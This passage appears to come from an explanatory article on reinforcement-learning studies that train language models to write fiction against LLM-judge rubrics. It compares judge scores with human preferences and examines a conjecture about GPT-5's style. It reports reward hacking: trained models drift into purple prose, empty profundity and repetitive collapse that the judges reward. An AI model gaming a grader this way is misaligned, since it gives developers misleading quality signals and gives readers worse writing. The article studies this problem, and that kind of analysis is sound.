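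Rajendhran and colleagues added overwrought language to the rubric's list of faults after models trained towards the listed strengths produced what the researchers call systematically purple prose. The final model's prose was still heavy. In one story set in Osaka, the air smells of "ozone, stale ramen broth, and overheated capacitors". A human annotator liked the story's flavour but found many of the puns too "try hard". Annotators also repeatedly noticed contradictory details and confusing transitions, although the rubric penalised incoherence too.

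The rubric also inflated the scores of short stories, the reverse of the usual length bias, because the judge had fewer sentences in which to find faults. Rajendhran and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the reward by roughly the square root of the ratio of the story's length to its target length. A story of half the target length keeps about 71% of its reward.

When all of a policy's drafts receive similar scores, the algorithm has little to learn from. Each training group therefore contained five drafts by the policy and one published human story for the same prompt. The algorithm compared the published story's score with the five drafts' mean score and gave the result a reduced weight, so the policy could still learn from better writing when its own drafts scored about the same.

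With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the final model scored 52.1 on the rubric, compared with 49.7 for a version trained without the human stories and 18.5 for the original Qwen model. Most of the gain therefore came from training on the judge's scores. The human stories seemed to help more on requests for 8,000 to 12,000 words, where the model scored 44.1 with them and 37.7 without them. Each version had only one training run, so the smaller of these differences could easily be due to chance.

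### Did people agree that the writing improved?

All these studies reported gains measured by LLM judges. The human checks were smaller, and only some compared the trained model with the one it started from.

| Study | Model compared with | Human verdict on the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Rajendhran and colleagues | Its starting model | Preferred 67.5% of the time, counting a tie as half |
| Rajendhran and colleagues | A Qwen model three times its size | Preferred 51.2% of the time, counting a tie as half |
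| Jia and colleagues | Its starting model | Better 47 times, equal 106, worse 13 |
| Jia and colleagues | The same model trained on a scalar reward | Better 28 times, equal 120, worse 18 |
| Liao and colleagues | A version trained on the writing reward alone | Better 45.5% of the time |

People found an improvement over the starting model in both studies that tested for one. For the *POLARIS* model, the 95% interval runs from 55% to 80% and is based on only two annotators. Some of the texts weren't fiction, since one prompt asked for the background to research on a supermarket's computer system.

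The LLM judge's ratings showed a larger improvement than people's did. Rajendhran and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash compare pairs of stories, then converted the results into Elo ratings. Their model led its starting model by 333 points and the larger Qwen model by 134, which on the usual Elo scale means it would win about 87% and 68% of the time. With human readers, it won 67.5% and 51.2% of the time. The judge and the people evaluated responses to different prompts, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the judge's figure was higher in both comparisons.

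Jia and colleagues' human test used Writing-R1, a version that started from a model already tuned for writing. The lengths in the earlier table are for a different version. The score of 47 to 13 is good evidence that training helped. The score of 28 to 18 against the scalar version is much weaker evidence, because two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven nearly one time in five.

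Liao and colleagues give a human win rate of 72.75% in their abstract but 45.5% in their results. Counting ties as half a win would reconcile the two figures only if their model never lost a comparison. They also report no human comparison with the starting model, so the human judgments show which reward worked better but not whether training improved the writing.

In *LongWriter-Zero*, three annotators compared the model's responses to user instructions with those of DeepSeek-R1 and a much larger Qwen model. They preferred LongWriter-Zero's responses overall, though they judged more comparisons to be ties than GPT-4.1 did. When Rajendhran and colleagues tested the same model on story prompts with an LLM judge, it came last of 15 entrants and its output was very repetitive. A model may therefore write fiction poorly even if people like its general writing.

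None of these human tests would have detected a policy that puts "galactic" in almost every story, because annotators judged responses individually or in pairs. To test for this kind of collapse, researchers could have each person read 20 stories by the same model for 20 unrelated prompts, then ask whether they wanted to read more.

### The conjecture about GPT-5

Christoph Heilig found in experiments that GPT models gave high literary marks to nonsense. He has conjectured that OpenAI optimised GPT-5 for LLM judges and that the model learned to write what they reward. The training studies make this plausible, because empty profundity, impressive vocabulary and purple prose all appeared in models trained on a grader's scores. The developers of those models published their methods.

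They can't show that the same thing happened at OpenAI, which hasn't disclosed what rewards it used for GPT-5's fiction. Outsiders can examine only the finished model, and its style has other possible causes. Human raters who read quickly may have rewarded ornate prose, or the model may have picked up the style from its training text. The high marks GPT-5 gives to nonsense aren't proof either, because a model could judge literary language poorly without having trained on a judge's scores.

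OpenAI could test the conjecture by comparing stories from versions of GPT-5 saved before and after reinforcement learning. If the strange metaphors became common only during that stage, it could then check which grader had scored them and whether that grader gave them higher scores than plainer sentences.
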